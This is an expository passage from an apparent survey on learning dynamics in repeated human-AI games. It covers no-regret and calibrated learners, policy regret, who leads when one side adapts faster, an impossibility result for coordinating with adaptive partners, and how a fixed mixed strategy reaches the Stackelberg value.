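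Calibration also doesn't make a person quick to notice a change. Over the 40 rounds of hare and 60 of stag, a forecaster who gave stag a 60 per cent chance every time would be perfectly calibrated, and would hunt hare throughout. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore also define adaptive calibration, which requires accuracy over every sufficiently long stretch of rounds, so a forecaster who stuck to 60 per cent through a long run of only stag would fail it.

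### What implies what, and what the human has to see

Some learning rules are both mean-based and free of external regret, but neither property implies the other. Exponential weights, with a suitable factor, has both. Fictitious play is mean-based but can have large regret. Deng and colleagues found games in which an AI earns more than its Stackelberg value V against any mean-based learner, and proved that it can't do so against a no-swap-regret learner. So a rule with no swap regret, which also has no external regret, can't be mean-based in every game.

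| Model of the human | What it implies | What the human has to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the last round | None of the others | The AI's last move |
| Fictitious play | Mean-based learning | How often the AI has made each move |
| Mean-based learning | None of the others | What each action would have earned, or only their own payoff |
| No external regret | No swap regret, if the human has two actions | The same |
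| No swap regret | No external regret | The same |
| Calibrated forecasts and best response | No swap regret, no external regret | The AI's move, after each round |

A human who tracks the AI's moves also has to know their own payoff table to find the best response. None of the models requires the human to know the AI's payoffs.

The models based on payoffs work even if the human sees only their own earnings, as in the experiment by Chasnov and colleagues, where people never saw the machine's actions. But the human then has to try every action occasionally. This matters a great deal in the stag hunt, because hare pays 3 whatever the AI does. A person who only hunts hare and sees only their own catch cannot know that the AI changed to stag after round 40.

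Hartline describes an algorithm for a learner that sees only the payoff of the action it chose. The algorithm divides each payoff by the probability with which it chose that action, and records a zero for the other actions. If it hunts stag with probability one tenth and earns 4, it records 40 for stag, which on average makes up for the nine rounds in ten when it records zero. These estimates are noisy, so learning takes longer. The best bound Hartline cites for this kind of algorithm is 1.24 points of regret per round after 100 rounds of the stag hunt, nearly double the bound for a learner that sees every payoff.

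### The AI's moves stay fixed in the comparison

Both formulas for regret change the human's actions but keep the AI's moves, a_t, the same. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk define the alternative payoff as what the player would have earned "assuming that her opponent's play remains the same". But if the AI reacts to the human, different human actions would have changed its moves.

Suppose the AI starts the stag hunt with hare and then copies whatever the human hunted in the previous round. A person who hunts hare for 100 rounds earns 300 and sees the AI hunt only hare. Against those moves stag would have earned nothing, so the person has no external regret and no swap regret. If they had hunted stag throughout, the AI would have joined them from the second round and they would have earned 396. They would have had no regret then either, so both ways of playing meet the standard. Trying stag once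 would not help much, because the AI copies it one round later, when the person may have gone back to hare.

In the prisoner's dilemma, external regret can penalize the better strategy. A human who cooperates for 100 rounds with an AI playing tit for tat earns 300. Defecting against the same 100 cooperative moves would have earned 400, so the cooperator has an external regret of 100. But actually defecting throughout would have earned 4 in the first round and 2 in each later one, or 202 in all. In the long run, a no-regret learner cannot keep cooperating like this, even though it earns much more than constant defection.

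The other models also leave out the learner's effect on the other player's behavior. The bidders studied by Braverman and colleagues value learning for its future benefits, but they don't consider how today's bid will affect the seller's decisions tomorrow. *Robust Repeated Auctions under Heterogeneous Buyer Behavior* (2018) treats buyers with no policy regret as a separate and more sophisticated type. Policy regret compares a player's results with what they would have gotten by playing differently, taking into account how the other player would have reacted. A no-regret learner can notice that the AI reacts, but the definition doesn't require it.

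### A weak test of competence

Researchers mostly use these standards to avoid specifying how people think. If a theorem holds for every no-regret learner, it holds for a person who follows hunches and for one who runs an algorithm, provided that both do well enough. Hartline calls no regret "a lower bound on rationality", because a player who always best-responds satisfies it too. That last claim needs a qualification when the other player reacts, as the cooperator facing tit for tat shows. Simple algorithms can achieve no regret, whereas computing a Nash equilibrium can be intractable even for a computer.

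Braverman and colleagues make a similar case for people who bid in online advertising auctions. Playing the equilibrium is unrealistic because a bidder would need accurate beliefs about everyone else and a great deal of computation, while learning which bids have paid off requires neither. As evidence, they cite a study of Bing's auctions by Nekipelov and colleagues, which found that for most bidders there was some value per click at which their bids left them with no regret.

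That evidence also shows that passing the test establishes little. The analysts don't know what a click is worth to a bidder, so they have to infer it from the same bids they are testing. In the method Hartline describes, they calculate the regret the bids would imply at each possible value and choose the value that implies the least. A bidder can therefore pass because the analysts chose a value that makes its bids look sensible.

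Low regret in one stretch of play is even weaker evidence of learning, because the definition concerns what a person would do against every possible AI. For example, over the 100 rounds of the stag hunt, a person who hunts hare out of habit and ignores the AI's moves has exactly the same regret as a fictitious player who has counted those moves perfectly. An observer could tell them apart only if the AI kept hunting stag past round 160. Experiments are needed to find out how well people fit any of these models.

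## Following: how the speed of adaptation decides who leads

A learner who best-responds to the other player's last move is easy to coordinate with if the other player stays put. But if both sides learn this way in the pure coordination game, where any match of labels gives each side a payoff of 1, they can mismatch every day and get nothing, although they want the same thing. Suppose that on Monday the AI labels by date and the technician by project. On Tuesday each adopts the label the other used on Monday, so they mismatch again. On Wednesday they switch back to their Monday labels, and the cycle repeats.

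### Someone has to stand still

The swapping ends as soon as only one of them switches on a given day. If the technician forgets to change on Tuesday, the AI's switch to project labels produces a match, and neither has a reason to change again. Swapping is also the only way such players can fail. *Networked Anti-Coordination Games Meet Graphical Dynamical Systems* (2023) cites a result by Goles and Martinez that when everyone in a coordination game revises at once, play either settles or alternates between two states.

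Jaggard, Schapira and colleagues (2015), in *Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing*, proved that play can oscillate forever in any game with unique best responses and at least two pure Nash equilibria. Whether it does depends on the starting point and the order of moves, but it can happen even if every player keeps getting turns. Longer memories don't prevent this if each player reacts only to a fixed number of the others' most recent moves.

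Jaggard and colleagues also describe a pair that always settles. In the lab example, the technician copies the AI. The AI labels by date until it sees the technician change from date to project, and labels by project from then on. After its first move, this AI changes its label at most once, so the technician catches up. But keeping the same label works only if the partner changes theirs. If the technician also waits for the AI to change, the labels never match, and no way of adapting suits every adaptive partner.

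Taking turns also stops the swapping, but it doesn't bring myopic players to the better label. In the original lab, where project labels are better for both, two players who start with dates and best-respond in turn will keep using dates. Patient players who look ahead do better. Lagunoff and Matsui (1996), in *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games*, showed that if two such players have identical payoffs and revise on alternate days, they reach the best match in every perfect equilibrium, where each player's plan is optimal from every point in the game onwards. The AI can switch to project on its day, knowing that its label will still be in place on the technician's turn. The technician then does best to join it, and the pair has lost one day. When both choose at once, each may stick to dates because it expects the other to.

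If the two prefer different labels, their relative speed can decide whose preferred label they settle on. Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues (2014), in *Asynchronicity and Coordination in Common and Opposing Interest Games*, studied pairs who prepare their choices before a deadline, get chances to revise them at random moments, and earn only from their final choices. In a battle of the sexes with a long enough preparation period, only one of the two matches remains an equilibrium outcome for almost all payoffs. Which one depends on the payoffs and on how often each player gets to revise. A player who may not get another chance to revise is partly committed to their current choice, which the other player has to take into account.

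### What two no-regret learners reach

Two no-regret learners could not swap labels for ever. Always labelling by date would have matched on half the days, so each side's external regret would stay at half a point a day. To say what such learners do reach, take a probability distribution over pairs of actions (a, b), with a for the AI and b for the human. It is a coarse correlated equilibrium if

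E[u_AI(a, b)] ≥ E[u_AI(a′, b)] for every fixed a′, and
E[u_H(a, b)] ≥ E[u_H(a, b′)] for every fixed b′,

where u_AI and u_H are the two players' payoffs. As Hartline explains, this is the no-regret condition in another form. Draw one round at random from the record of play. The left side is then what the player earned on average, and the right side is what a fixed action would have earned against the other's actual moves. If both players still have some regret, the record satisfies the condition up to an error no larger than the bigger regret per round, a version that *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) states for any number of players. So when both sides are no-regret learners, their average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

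That set can be large, and it includes poor outcomes, although each player earns at least what their safest action guarantees. In the stag hunt, that minimum is 3. Two people who hunt hare forever earn exactly 3 and still meet the standard, even though each would earn 4 if both hunted stag. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) gives a more extreme case. In some congestion games, where players compete for shared resources, there are no-regret algorithms that approach a coarse correlated equilibrium quickly while every player uses a strictly dominated action in every round. The standard allows even this, but the algorithms are adversarially chosen, so the result is weak evidence about how people play.

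The result also applies only to average play. Hartline gives a version of rock-paper-scissors in which two players who keep best-responding to each other cycle through the same six pairs of actions forever, even though their average play is a correlated equilibrium.

### A fast side and a slow side

None of this makes either player the leader, but Zrnic and colleagues showed how a difference in speed can. They model a decision-maker, such as a bank that scores loan applicants, and a population of people who adjust their behaviour to get better scores. Time is divided into epochs. In each epoch, the slower side updates once and then the faster side updates τ times. If τ is large, the faster side has time to come close to its best response to whatever the slower side chose, which puts the slower side in the leader's position.

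In the lab where the AI prefers project labels and the technician prefers date labels, the side that adapts faster ends up following. Suppose the technician chooses a label once a month, while the AI copies the technician's label from the previous day. Apart from a day of mismatch after each change, the technician earns 2 a day in a month of date labels and 1 a day in a month of project labels. A technician who compares the two months will stay with dates, the human-led outcome. If the AI chooses monthly and the technician adjusts daily, the same comparison leads the AI to choose project labels.

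Zrnic and colleagues need the slow side and the fast side to learn in different ways. Write y for the human side's action, x for the AI's, and ℓ(y, x) for the human side's loss, which they want to keep small. If the AI is slow, the people's τ updates within an epoch must satisfy

(1/τ) Σ ℓ(y_j, x) − min over y of ℓ(y, x) → 0 as τ grows.

This is ordinary external regret against an AI that really does hold still. If the AI is fast, let r(y) be its reaction to y. Over T epochs, the people must satisfy

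(1/T) Σ ℓ(y_t, r(y_t)) − min over y of ℓ(y, r(y)) → 0 as T grows.

In the second condition, the AI's action changes along with the human's, as in policy regret. Zrnic and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers rewrite their emails once a week, the number of clicks they get that week depends on how the retrained filter treats the new emails, and hardly at all on how the old filter would have treated them.

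The model also assumes that each side has a unique best response and that each of the two Stackelberg equilibria is unique. If best responses weren't unique, the slow side could not tell which of several equally good replies it would get. The losses must also change smoothly with the actions, so the theorems don't directly cover payoff tables with two actions, although the same reasoning applies in the lab.

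For a slow AI, Zrnic and colleagues analyse a trial-and-error method. The AI changes its model slightly in a random direction, keeps the change for an epoch, measures its loss once people have responded, and uses the result to decide which way to move. If the loss after people respond is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the model, the AI's average loss approaches its loss in the AI-led outcome. The bound on the remaining gap shrinks with the fourth root of the number of epochs, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as many epochs. Donahue and colleagues describe later work on a similar idea, in which the leader waits for the follower to partly converge and obtains its Stackelberg value in the limit.

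Epochs can stay the same length if people improve steadily by small steps and their loss has enough curvature, because people begin each epoch where they ended the last one. If they started afresh every time, their relearning would worsen the AI's results in every epoch.

A fast AI has an easier task because it only has to minimise its own loss against people's current behaviour, using any method that converges within the epoch. As τ grows, people's loss approaches that of a leader who made the same choices. If people also meet the second condition and adjust their behaviour continuously in response to what has happened, both sides' average losses approach those of the human-led outcome. Zrnic and colleagues prove this only in the limit, with τ going to infinity before T does, and give no convergence rate.

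The stag hunt shows roughly how much slower the human has to be. Suppose both hunt hare, and the AI best-responds to the human's previous move. A human who switches to stag earns 0 in the first round and 4 in each later one, or 4(τ − 1) over τ rounds. Hare would have earned 3τ. Stag earns more only if τ is greater than 4, so a person who tries it for three rounds will conclude that it is worse, while one who tries it for twenty will find that it earns 76 against hare's 60.

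### Why both sides may want the human to lead

Zrnic and colleagues studied logistic regression, a standard method for sorting cases into two classes, in a model where people whose true label is negative can change their features by a limited amount to look positive. They found that neither side does worse when the people lead than when the AI leads, and for some settings both do strictly better.

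The reason is easier to see in linear regression, which they also solve. Suppose an AI predicts an outcome from one feature, with invented numbers. The correct weight on the feature is 1, and people can inflate the feature by up to 2. If they inflate it by s and the AI gives it weight w, their scores rise by sw. Leaving out noise that neither side can affect, the AI's loss is

½[(1 − w)² + (sw)²].

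The first term is the cost of relying on the feature too little, and the second is the cost of believing the inflated values.

| | Inflation s | Weight w | People's gain | AI's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI leads** | 2 | 1/5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **People lead** | 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When the AI leads, people inflate the feature by the full 2 whatever positive weight it commits to, so it gives the feature almost no weight. When people lead, they know that the AI will respond to inflation of s with the weight 1/(1 + s²). Their gain is then s/(1 + s²), which is highest at s = 1. They stop there because inflating more would lower the weight enough to reduce their gain. The AI cannot get this restraint by leading, because no fixed weight makes people inflate less.

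A similar argument covers logistic regression. People who lead can always commit to the behaviour they would have shown if the AI had led. The AI's model is already the best reply to that behaviour, so leading can't leave them worse off than following. The AI's loss is greatest under the manipulation that helps people most. If the AI leads, it has to prepare for the worst manipulation its model could provoke, but as a follower it can fit its model to the manipulation that occurs.

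Zrnic and colleagues checked this in simulations where algorithms played both sides, including the people. Each simulation ran for 50,000 epochs, with 200 fast updates per epoch. When the simulated people could manipulate their features a lot and no more than half the cases were positive, both sides clearly did better with the people leading. With less room to manipulate, or with 90 per cent positive cases, the outcomes were the same whichever side led.

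Whether a player prefers to lead or follow depends on the game. In the battle of the sexes, each side wants to lead, so each would want to adapt more slowly than the other. Zrnic and colleagues point out that if both sides slow down to gain the lead, they may not interact at all. In their theorems, they avoid this contest by assuming that people adapt at a fixed pace and that the AI can measure that pace and choose its own.

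The human may not be the slower learner, either. *When Should AI Follow?* (2025) models humans as fast learners who rely on recent events and AI as a slow learner that weighs everything in its memory equally. Such an AI may be slow enough to lead, but the paper describes slow learning as prone to amplifying whatever history it inherits. An AI that has inherited a record of date labels would be slow to try anything else.

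### What the slow side has to learn from

Slowness alone doesn't make a player the leader. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) also treats the slow player as the leader and the fast one as the follower, but it gives them different learning rules. The follower adjusts its action to improve its own payoff as if the leader's action were fixed, while the leader also accounts for how the follower's action would change in response.

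Once both players in the stag hunt are hunting hare, a human who judges each action against the AI's current move will stay with hare, and so will an AI that follows. Reacting faster would not help the AI, because the human never switches. Zrnic and colleagues call people no-regret learners under both of their conditions, but this human has no external regret and still fails the second condition.

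A mistake could move the pair from hare to stag. If the human accidentally hunted stag for a whole epoch, a fast AI would join in, and stag would then be the human's best response to the AI's current action. Another mistake could take them back to hare in the same way. If the two adapted at the same speed and the human best-responded to the AI's last move, the first mistake would instead start them swapping actions, like the mismatched pair in the lab.

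The regression example has the same weakness. Suppose people are inflating by 1 and the AI gives the feature a weight of 1/2. At that weight, inflating by 2 would raise their gain from 0.5 to 1, so people who judge by the current model inflate by 2. The AI then retrains and lowers the weight to 1/5, which reduces their gain to 0.4. The weight is still positive, so they keep inflating by 2. Play ends at the AI-led outcome even though the AI only followed, and both sides lose the benefit of having the people lead.

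An AI must meet the same requirement to lead. In Schipper's game, an AI that updates once a month but picks the best row for the human's current column will choose row b every time and earn 13. To find out that row c can earn 15, it has to play row c long enough for the human to move to column a.

Zrnic and colleagues treat the whole population as one player with one aggregate action. But a single loan applicant barely affects the bank's model, so even an applicant who learns from results after the bank has retrained will find that inflating more helps. Restraint helps only if many people show it together. The ride-sharing drivers who raised fares by going offline had to coordinate. One person working with one AI doesn't have this problem, because the AI reacts to that person alone.

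Whether such a person meets the second condition depends partly on what they look at. Someone who tracks the AI's every move and works out what stag would have yielded against those moves will stay with hare. Someone who sees only their own catch, and hunts stag for a month and hare for a month, will find that stag yields more. The second person knows less about the AI but makes the comparison that leading requires. Chasnov and colleagues varied a machine's speed of adaptation to test whether people come to lead it when it adapts faster.

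## Why no adaptive AI can coordinate with every adaptive human

An AI learning to play with a person faces the same difficulty as a person learning to play with an AI. The person reacts to the AI, so the AI's own actions partly cause the behaviour it observes.

### What the AI regrets

Suppose the technician can also write both labels on every sample. This always works but takes longer. The AI can use only one label. Both players get the same payoff:

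| | Technician: date | Technician: project | Technician: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI: date** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **AI: project** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The payoffs come from *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies in Repeated Games* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022), which leaves the actions unnamed. In the paper's example, the partner follows a grim-trigger strategy, which punishes a single deviation forever. Here, the partner is a technician who labels by date as long as the AI does, but if the AI ever uses a project label, the technician writes both labels from then on.

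Suppose the AI opens with project. It earns 0 on the first day and 1 on each of the next 99 days, whatever it does. Against the technician's actual moves, date labels would have earned 2 + 99 = 101. If the AI keeps using project labels, it earns 99, so its external regret is 2 points in 100 days and shrinks towards zero per day. Its policy regret is

max over a of Σ u(a, b_t(a)) − Σ u(a_t, b_t),

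where u is now the AI's payoff, a_t and b_t are again the moves of the AI and the human, and b_t(a) is what the human would have done in round t if the AI had played a from the start. (External regret has b_t in place of b_t(a).) Using date labels throughout would have earned 200, so the policy regret is 101, or about one point a day, and it keeps growing at that rate.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, defined policy regret because external regret compares the learner with an impossible alternative, in which the learner makes different moves but the other player still reacts to the original ones. They add that a learner can lower its external regret without earning more, by provoking moves against which no action would have done well. The AI in the lab has done this by accident.

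### A mistake with no way back

Now suppose the AI doesn't know which label the technician expects. Half the technicians are as described, and the other half expect project labels and give up on single labels if the AI ever uses date. The AI's first label wins over one type and permanently loses the other. If it opens with date with probability p, its long-run average is at most 1 + p with the first type and 2 − p with the second. The most it can guarantee is 1.5, by choosing its first label with a coin toss, whereas an AI that knew the type would average 2.

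Arora and colleagues use an equally unforgiving opponent to prove that no learner can drive its policy regret per round to zero against every opponent. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the learner has probability p of opening with some action, an opponent who punishes that opening for ever reduces the learner's expected payoff by at least p per round.

Loftin and Oliehoek concede that grim triggers may seem unrealistic in a cooperative task, but they find it reasonable that someone might retreat to a safe option when a partner doesn't at first behave as expected. Their main result, however, concerns people who never retreat permanently.

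### Flexible and open-ended partners

A partner is flexible if the AI can find out within a bounded time what any strategy is worth, whatever has happened before. Formally, each strategy e that the AI is considering has a long-run value μ, and there are constants c and r > 1/4 such that, after any history,

E |average payoff from playing e for the next s rounds − μ| ≤ c / s^r.

A technician who copies the AI's last label is flexible. Whatever the AI did before, trying a label for s days causes at most one mismatch, so the average payoff over those days is within 2/s of the long-run value of 2. The grim-trigger technician is not flexible, because the value of date labels depends on whether the AI has ever used project labels.

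Every flexible partner is also open-ended, but open-endedness is a weaker condition. A partner is open-ended if, after any history, playing e for ever earns the same long-run average μ. No mistake lowers this average permanently, but recovery can take arbitrarily long.

Fictitious play, which best-responds to the AI's average past behaviour, shows the difference between being open-ended and being flexible. After 1,000 days of date labels, a technician using this rule keeps using them until the AI has used project labels about 1,000 times. A 500-day trial would earn the AI nothing, although project labels are worth 2 a day in the long run. After 10,000 days of date labels, even a 5,000-day trial would fail. No fixed length of trial is always enough, so the technician is not flexible. But the technician always switches eventually if the AI keeps using project labels, and Loftin and Oliehoek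 prove that fictitious play is open-ended towards fixed actions in every finite game where the two players' payoffs are identical.

This matters because known learning methods with guarantees rely on something close to flexibility. The most tolerant method Loftin and Oliehoek cite, by Poland and Hutter, allows the necessary trial length to grow more slowly than the fourth root of the number of rounds played. With fictitious play, the necessary length grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

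### The impossibility theorem

Suppose there are N labels, and a match pays 1 while a mismatch pays 0. The AI knows the payoffs and has to do as well as the best single label would have done. Loftin and Oliehoek prove that if N is at least 3, then for every learning algorithm there is an open-ended partner against whom the AI's long-run policy regret per round is at least

½ ((N − 2)/N − δ)².

Here δ is any positive number smaller than (N − 2)/N, and the partner can make it as small as they like. With three labels, the bound approaches ½ × (1/3)² = 1/18, so the partner can hold the AI to an average of about 0.944 when some label would have earned 1. With ten labels, the bound approaches ½ × 0.8² = 0.32, which leaves the AI with 0.68. With very many labels, the bound approaches one half. With two labels, it would be zero, so the theorem doesn't cover the original lab.

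The theorem covers AIs that lead as well as AIs that follow. An AI that picks one label on the first day and never changes it is still using an algorithm, and some partner would match only a different label.

#### If the AI eventually settles

Suppose there are ten labels and an AI always settles on one of them eventually. If it faced someone who labelled at random, it would almost certainly settle by some day, say day 200. At least one label must have no more than a 1/10 chance of being the one it settles on. Call this label "colour".

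The partner labels at random for 200 days. After that, they label by colour if the AI used colour the day before, and at random otherwise. This partner is open-ended because an AI that started using colour at any point and kept using it would eventually match every day. But the AI sees only random labels until day 200, and by then it has probably settled on something else. If so, it matches on one day in ten and never learns that using colour would work. Its average is at most about 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

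#### If the AI never stops exploring

An AI that keeps exploring will eventually try colour again, but it will also drop it again, and a partner who knows its algorithm can work out roughly when. If the AI will almost certainly drop its current label within 50 days, the partner labels at random for 50 days and only then starts to match that label. If the AI holds the next label for 500 days, the partner labels at random for 500. Any label would earn 1 a day in the long run if the AI stayed with it, but the AI nearly always leaves too early and matches its partner only one day in ten.

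The game never ends, so even a small chance of misjudging the wait would add up. Each time the AI changes labels, the partner therefore halves the risk they accept. Longer trials don't help the AI, because the partner accounts for them when choosing how long to wait.

An AI could also decide at random whether to settle, so that with probability γ it never does. The partner then uses whichever of the two methods causes the AI the larger loss. Let x = (N − 2)/N − δ. The AI minimizes the larger loss by choosing γ = x/(1 + x), which makes that loss x²/(1 + x). When δ is negligible, this is about 0.083 for three labels and 0.36 for ten. The theorem gives a simpler, slightly weaker bound.

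| AI's algorithm | Smallest loss per round, 3 labels | Smallest loss per round, 10 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Always settles | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Never settles | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Any algorithm (theorem) | 0.06 | 0.32 |

Policy regret counts the AI's early mistakes, which may be too harsh. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore also consider a version that compares the AI with what each label could still earn after the worst possible start. In the grim-trigger example, the AI's early mistakes no longer count as regret, because neither label earns more than 1 after a bad start. But with an open-ended partner, a bad start makes no long-run difference, so the bound stays the same.

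### Partners with a short memory

A positive result requires stronger assumptions about the human. Arora and colleagues assume that the other player reacts only to the learner's last m actions. They make an ordinary no-regret learner repeat each action for a block of τ rounds, with τ greater than m, and give it only the average payoff of each block. The learner's earlier actions can affect only the first m rounds of a block, so most of that average reflects how the other player responds to the current action.

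If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the original learner's external regret over J rounds is at most R(J), then its policy regret over T rounds is at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Longer blocks reduce the second term, the loss from rounds affected by earlier actions, but leave fewer blocks to learn from. Suppose R(J) = √J and the human reacts only to the AI's last move. Blocks of 10 rounds in a game of 1,000 rounds give a bound of 0.21 points per round. Blocks of 100 in a game of a million rounds lower the bound to 0.02. The learner doesn't need m as an input, but the bound gets worse as m grows.

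### Flexible partners

de Farias and Megiddo, in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, give a method for flexible partners called the strategic experts algorithm. The "experts" are the strategies it chooses between, which can be as simple as always cooperating. It plays in phases. In phase i, it picks a strategy at random with probability 1/i, and otherwise picks the one with the best average so far. When it picks a strategy for the nth time, it plays it for n rounds. It judges the strategy only by what it earned while in use, and ignores what it might have earned against the other player's moves in other rounds.

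In the prisoner's dilemma against tit for tat, the average payoff is close to 3 over long phases of cooperation and close to 2 over long phases of defection, so the algorithm comes to cooperate. An AI that minimises external regret learns to defect instead.

If the partner is flexible towards all the strategies, the algorithm's long-run average payoff is, with probability one, at least as high as the best strategy would have earned if used throughout. Against other partners, the algorithm is only guaranteed to do at least as well as each strategy did in the rounds when that strategy was in use, and a strategy may have done badly in those rounds because of the AI's earlier actions. The algorithm also never stops exploring, so the partner who keeps extending the wait defeats it.

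de Farias and Megiddo expect people who give more weight to recent events to be flexible in many cases. Suppose the technician best-responds to the AI's record but discounts each day by 10 per cent relative to the next. After any number of days of date labels, seven days of project labels are enough to outweigh them, because 0.9⁷ is less than one half. A technician who never forgets needs 1,000 days of project labels after 1,000 days of date labels.

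### Partners who change slowly

The AI may also be able to keep up with a partner who changes only gradually. Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes*, study an AI and a partner who share a reward and repeat a multi-step task in which their actions affect the situation they face next. After each of T attempts, the AI sees how the partner behaved. Between attempts, the partner's probabilities of choosing each action may change by a total of order T^−α, for some α greater than 0.

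The AI's regret then grows no faster than T raised to the power 1 − 3α/7 or 1/4, whichever is larger, so its average regret per attempt approaches zero as T grows. The algorithm relies on recent attempts and averages over windows of different lengths. This keeps its behaviour from changing abruptly, since a person might respond badly to abrupt changes. If the partner's changes don't shrink as T grows, making the average regret approach zero in general would require solving a problem that computer scientists widely believe to be intractable.

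This condition rules out a technician who switches labels overnight. In a game of 1,000 days with α = ½ and a limit of exactly T^−½, the technician would need at least 63 days to go from always choosing date to always choosing project.

The guarantee also doesn't account for the AI's effect on the partner, because Radanovic and colleagues measure regret against the partner's actual behaviour, as external regret does. To bound the pair's joint return, they add a condition called smoothness, which limits how much the partner's poor choices can lower the return when the AI plays its part of the best joint plan. The pair is then guaranteed at least a fraction λ/(1 + μ) of the best possible return in the long run, where λ and μ depend on the task.

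In the original lab, that fraction is zero. The AI's part of the best plan is to use project labels, which earn nothing while the technician uses date labels. The AI could have no regret and still use date labels forever with a technician who never switches.

### Partners who adapt for a reason

The partner in the impossibility proof withholds cooperation just long enough to defeat the AI, and gains nothing by it. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest considering only partners whose way of adapting makes sense given what they believe about the AI. For instance, a partner might use a complicated strategy only if they expected it to earn more than a simpler one. A technician who is certain that the AI will use date labels has no reason to prepare a grim trigger, because always using date labels earns as much.

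In *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (2023), Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek propose a model of "socially intelligent" agents. Each agent must be a competent learner, for example one with low external regret against any partner. When two of them play each other, they must also do about as well as they would in some Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both. In the original lab, this means matching on project. In the prisoner's dilemma, it requires only mutual defection, the stage game's only equilibrium.

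Even these partners can be hard for an outsider to coordinate with. Suppose technicians open with date, project, project, then coordinate immediately with anyone who does the same and fall back on ordinary no-regret learning with everyone else. An AI that opens at random has a one in eight chance of matching the sequence. Loftin and colleagues point out that if it gets the sequence wrong, it has to be able to cooperate with any competent learner, and they leave open whether a single agent can.

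*On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) proves that the assumptions are not enough if the AI doesn't know its partner's payoffs. It also proves a positive result for the case where the AI can first watch members of the population play each other and see their payoffs. With a new partner, the AI imitates the population's opening moves until the pair is cooperating. It then commits to a mixed strategy against which the partner's best response earns them, on average, at least about as much as they have earned so far. A partner with low external regret will end up earning nearly as much as that best response would.

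The AI therefore follows first and leads afterwards. It needs only enough examples to imitate the opening. With two labels, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible records of a five-day opening, compared with about 10⁶⁰ for a 100-day game. The guarantee covers only the partner's payoff, although Loftin and colleagues expect the AI will usually do well too in practical cooperative tasks. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (2025) applies the same population model to conversational AI.

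### How much the worst case resembles a person

The partner in the proof knows the AI's whole algorithm and can calculate when it is likely to change labels. If the AI may or may not settle, there may be no computer program that can do that calculation, and Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable AI could succeed with every computable open-ended partner. In the game with ten labels and an AI that never settles, a partner with the same payoffs as the AI would also earn about 0.1 a day instead of nearly 1, so a technician who wanted to find their samples seems to have little reason to act this way.

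Parts of the behaviour are easier to recognise. A technician who has seen the AI abandon three labelling schemes might reasonably wait longer before adopting the fourth, without knowing the algorithm or wanting the AI to fail. If the AI treated each wait as evidence that the new scheme didn't work, it would abandon the fourth too, giving the technician even more reason to wait next time.

The assumptions behind the positive results may not fit people either. Loftin and colleagues think it unlikely that most real agents, including humans, use a no-regret algorithm. They find it more realistic that people model their partner from past behaviour and respond to that model, as in fictitious play. If people also forget, they may well be flexible, in which case the strategic experts algorithm would work with them in the long run.

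But people don't play forever, and in a short game a partner who adapts slowly can be as bad for the AI as an unforgiving one. After 1,000 days of date labels, the technician who never forgets would need about 1,000 days of project labels before switching. If the project ends on day 1,500, they won't switch before it ends.

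## Leading with a steady strategy

An AI that must find by trial and error which action its partner will eventually adapt to may give up too early. It has less to discover if it already knows the human's payoffs. If the human is a no-regret learner, the AI can then choose one mixture in advance, play it every round, and average almost its Stackelberg value V, without knowing how the human learns or seeing what the human does.

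### Why a fixed mixture is enough

As before, let x be the AI's best commitment and b the human's reply to it. The mixture x often leaves the human indifferent between b and some other action, so the human could choose the other action in every round and still have no regret. In the proof by Deng and colleagues, the AI prevents this by giving the human a small but definite reason to choose b.

1. Find another mixture, x′, against which b beats each of the human's other actions by at least some amount κ > 0. Such a mixture exists as long as b is not weakly dominated.
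2. In every round, play x* = (1 − δ)x + δx′, where δ is small. Against x, b is at least as good as anything else. Against x′ it is better by κ, so against x* it is better by at least δκ.
3. Count the rounds in which the human does something else. Each one adds at least δκ to their expected regret. If that regret is at most R(T) over T rounds, the human strays in at most R(T)/(δκ) rounds on average.
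4. Add up the AI's payoffs. When the human chooses b, the AI averages V − δ(V − u_L(x′, b)). A round in which the human strays costs it at most D more, where D is the gap between its highest and lowest payoffs.

The AI's expected total is therefore at least

VT − δ(V − u_L(x′, b))T − D·R(T)/(δκ).

The AI can make the first loss per round as small as it likes by choosing a small δ. The other loss per round shrinks toward zero as the game gets longer, because a no-regret learner's R(T) grows more slowly than T.

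Step 3 assumes that the AI draws a new action each round and that the human can't predict the draw. A human who could predict it might earn more than any single action would have earned, and could then stray often with no regret.

In Schipper's game, the AI wants the human in column a. Its best commitment, an equal mix of its two rows, is worth V = 15.5 but leaves the human indifferent between columns a and b. Against row c, column a gives the human 1 point more than column b, so row c alone can serve as x′, with κ = 1. The AI then plays row b with probability (1 − δ)/2. It averages 15.5 − δ/2 when the human picks column a, but only 11 − 2δ when they pick column b.

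If the human's regret over T rounds is at most √T points, the bound is best when δ = 3/T^(1/4).

| Rounds | How often the AI plays row b | Most rounds the human spends in column b, on average | AI's guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 11 | 14.4 |
| 10,000 | 35% | 333 | 15.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 45% | 10,500 | 15.4 |

All three averages exceed the 13 that the AI gets in the Nash equilibrium, but in the short game the AI has to play row c almost all the time to be sure of its result.

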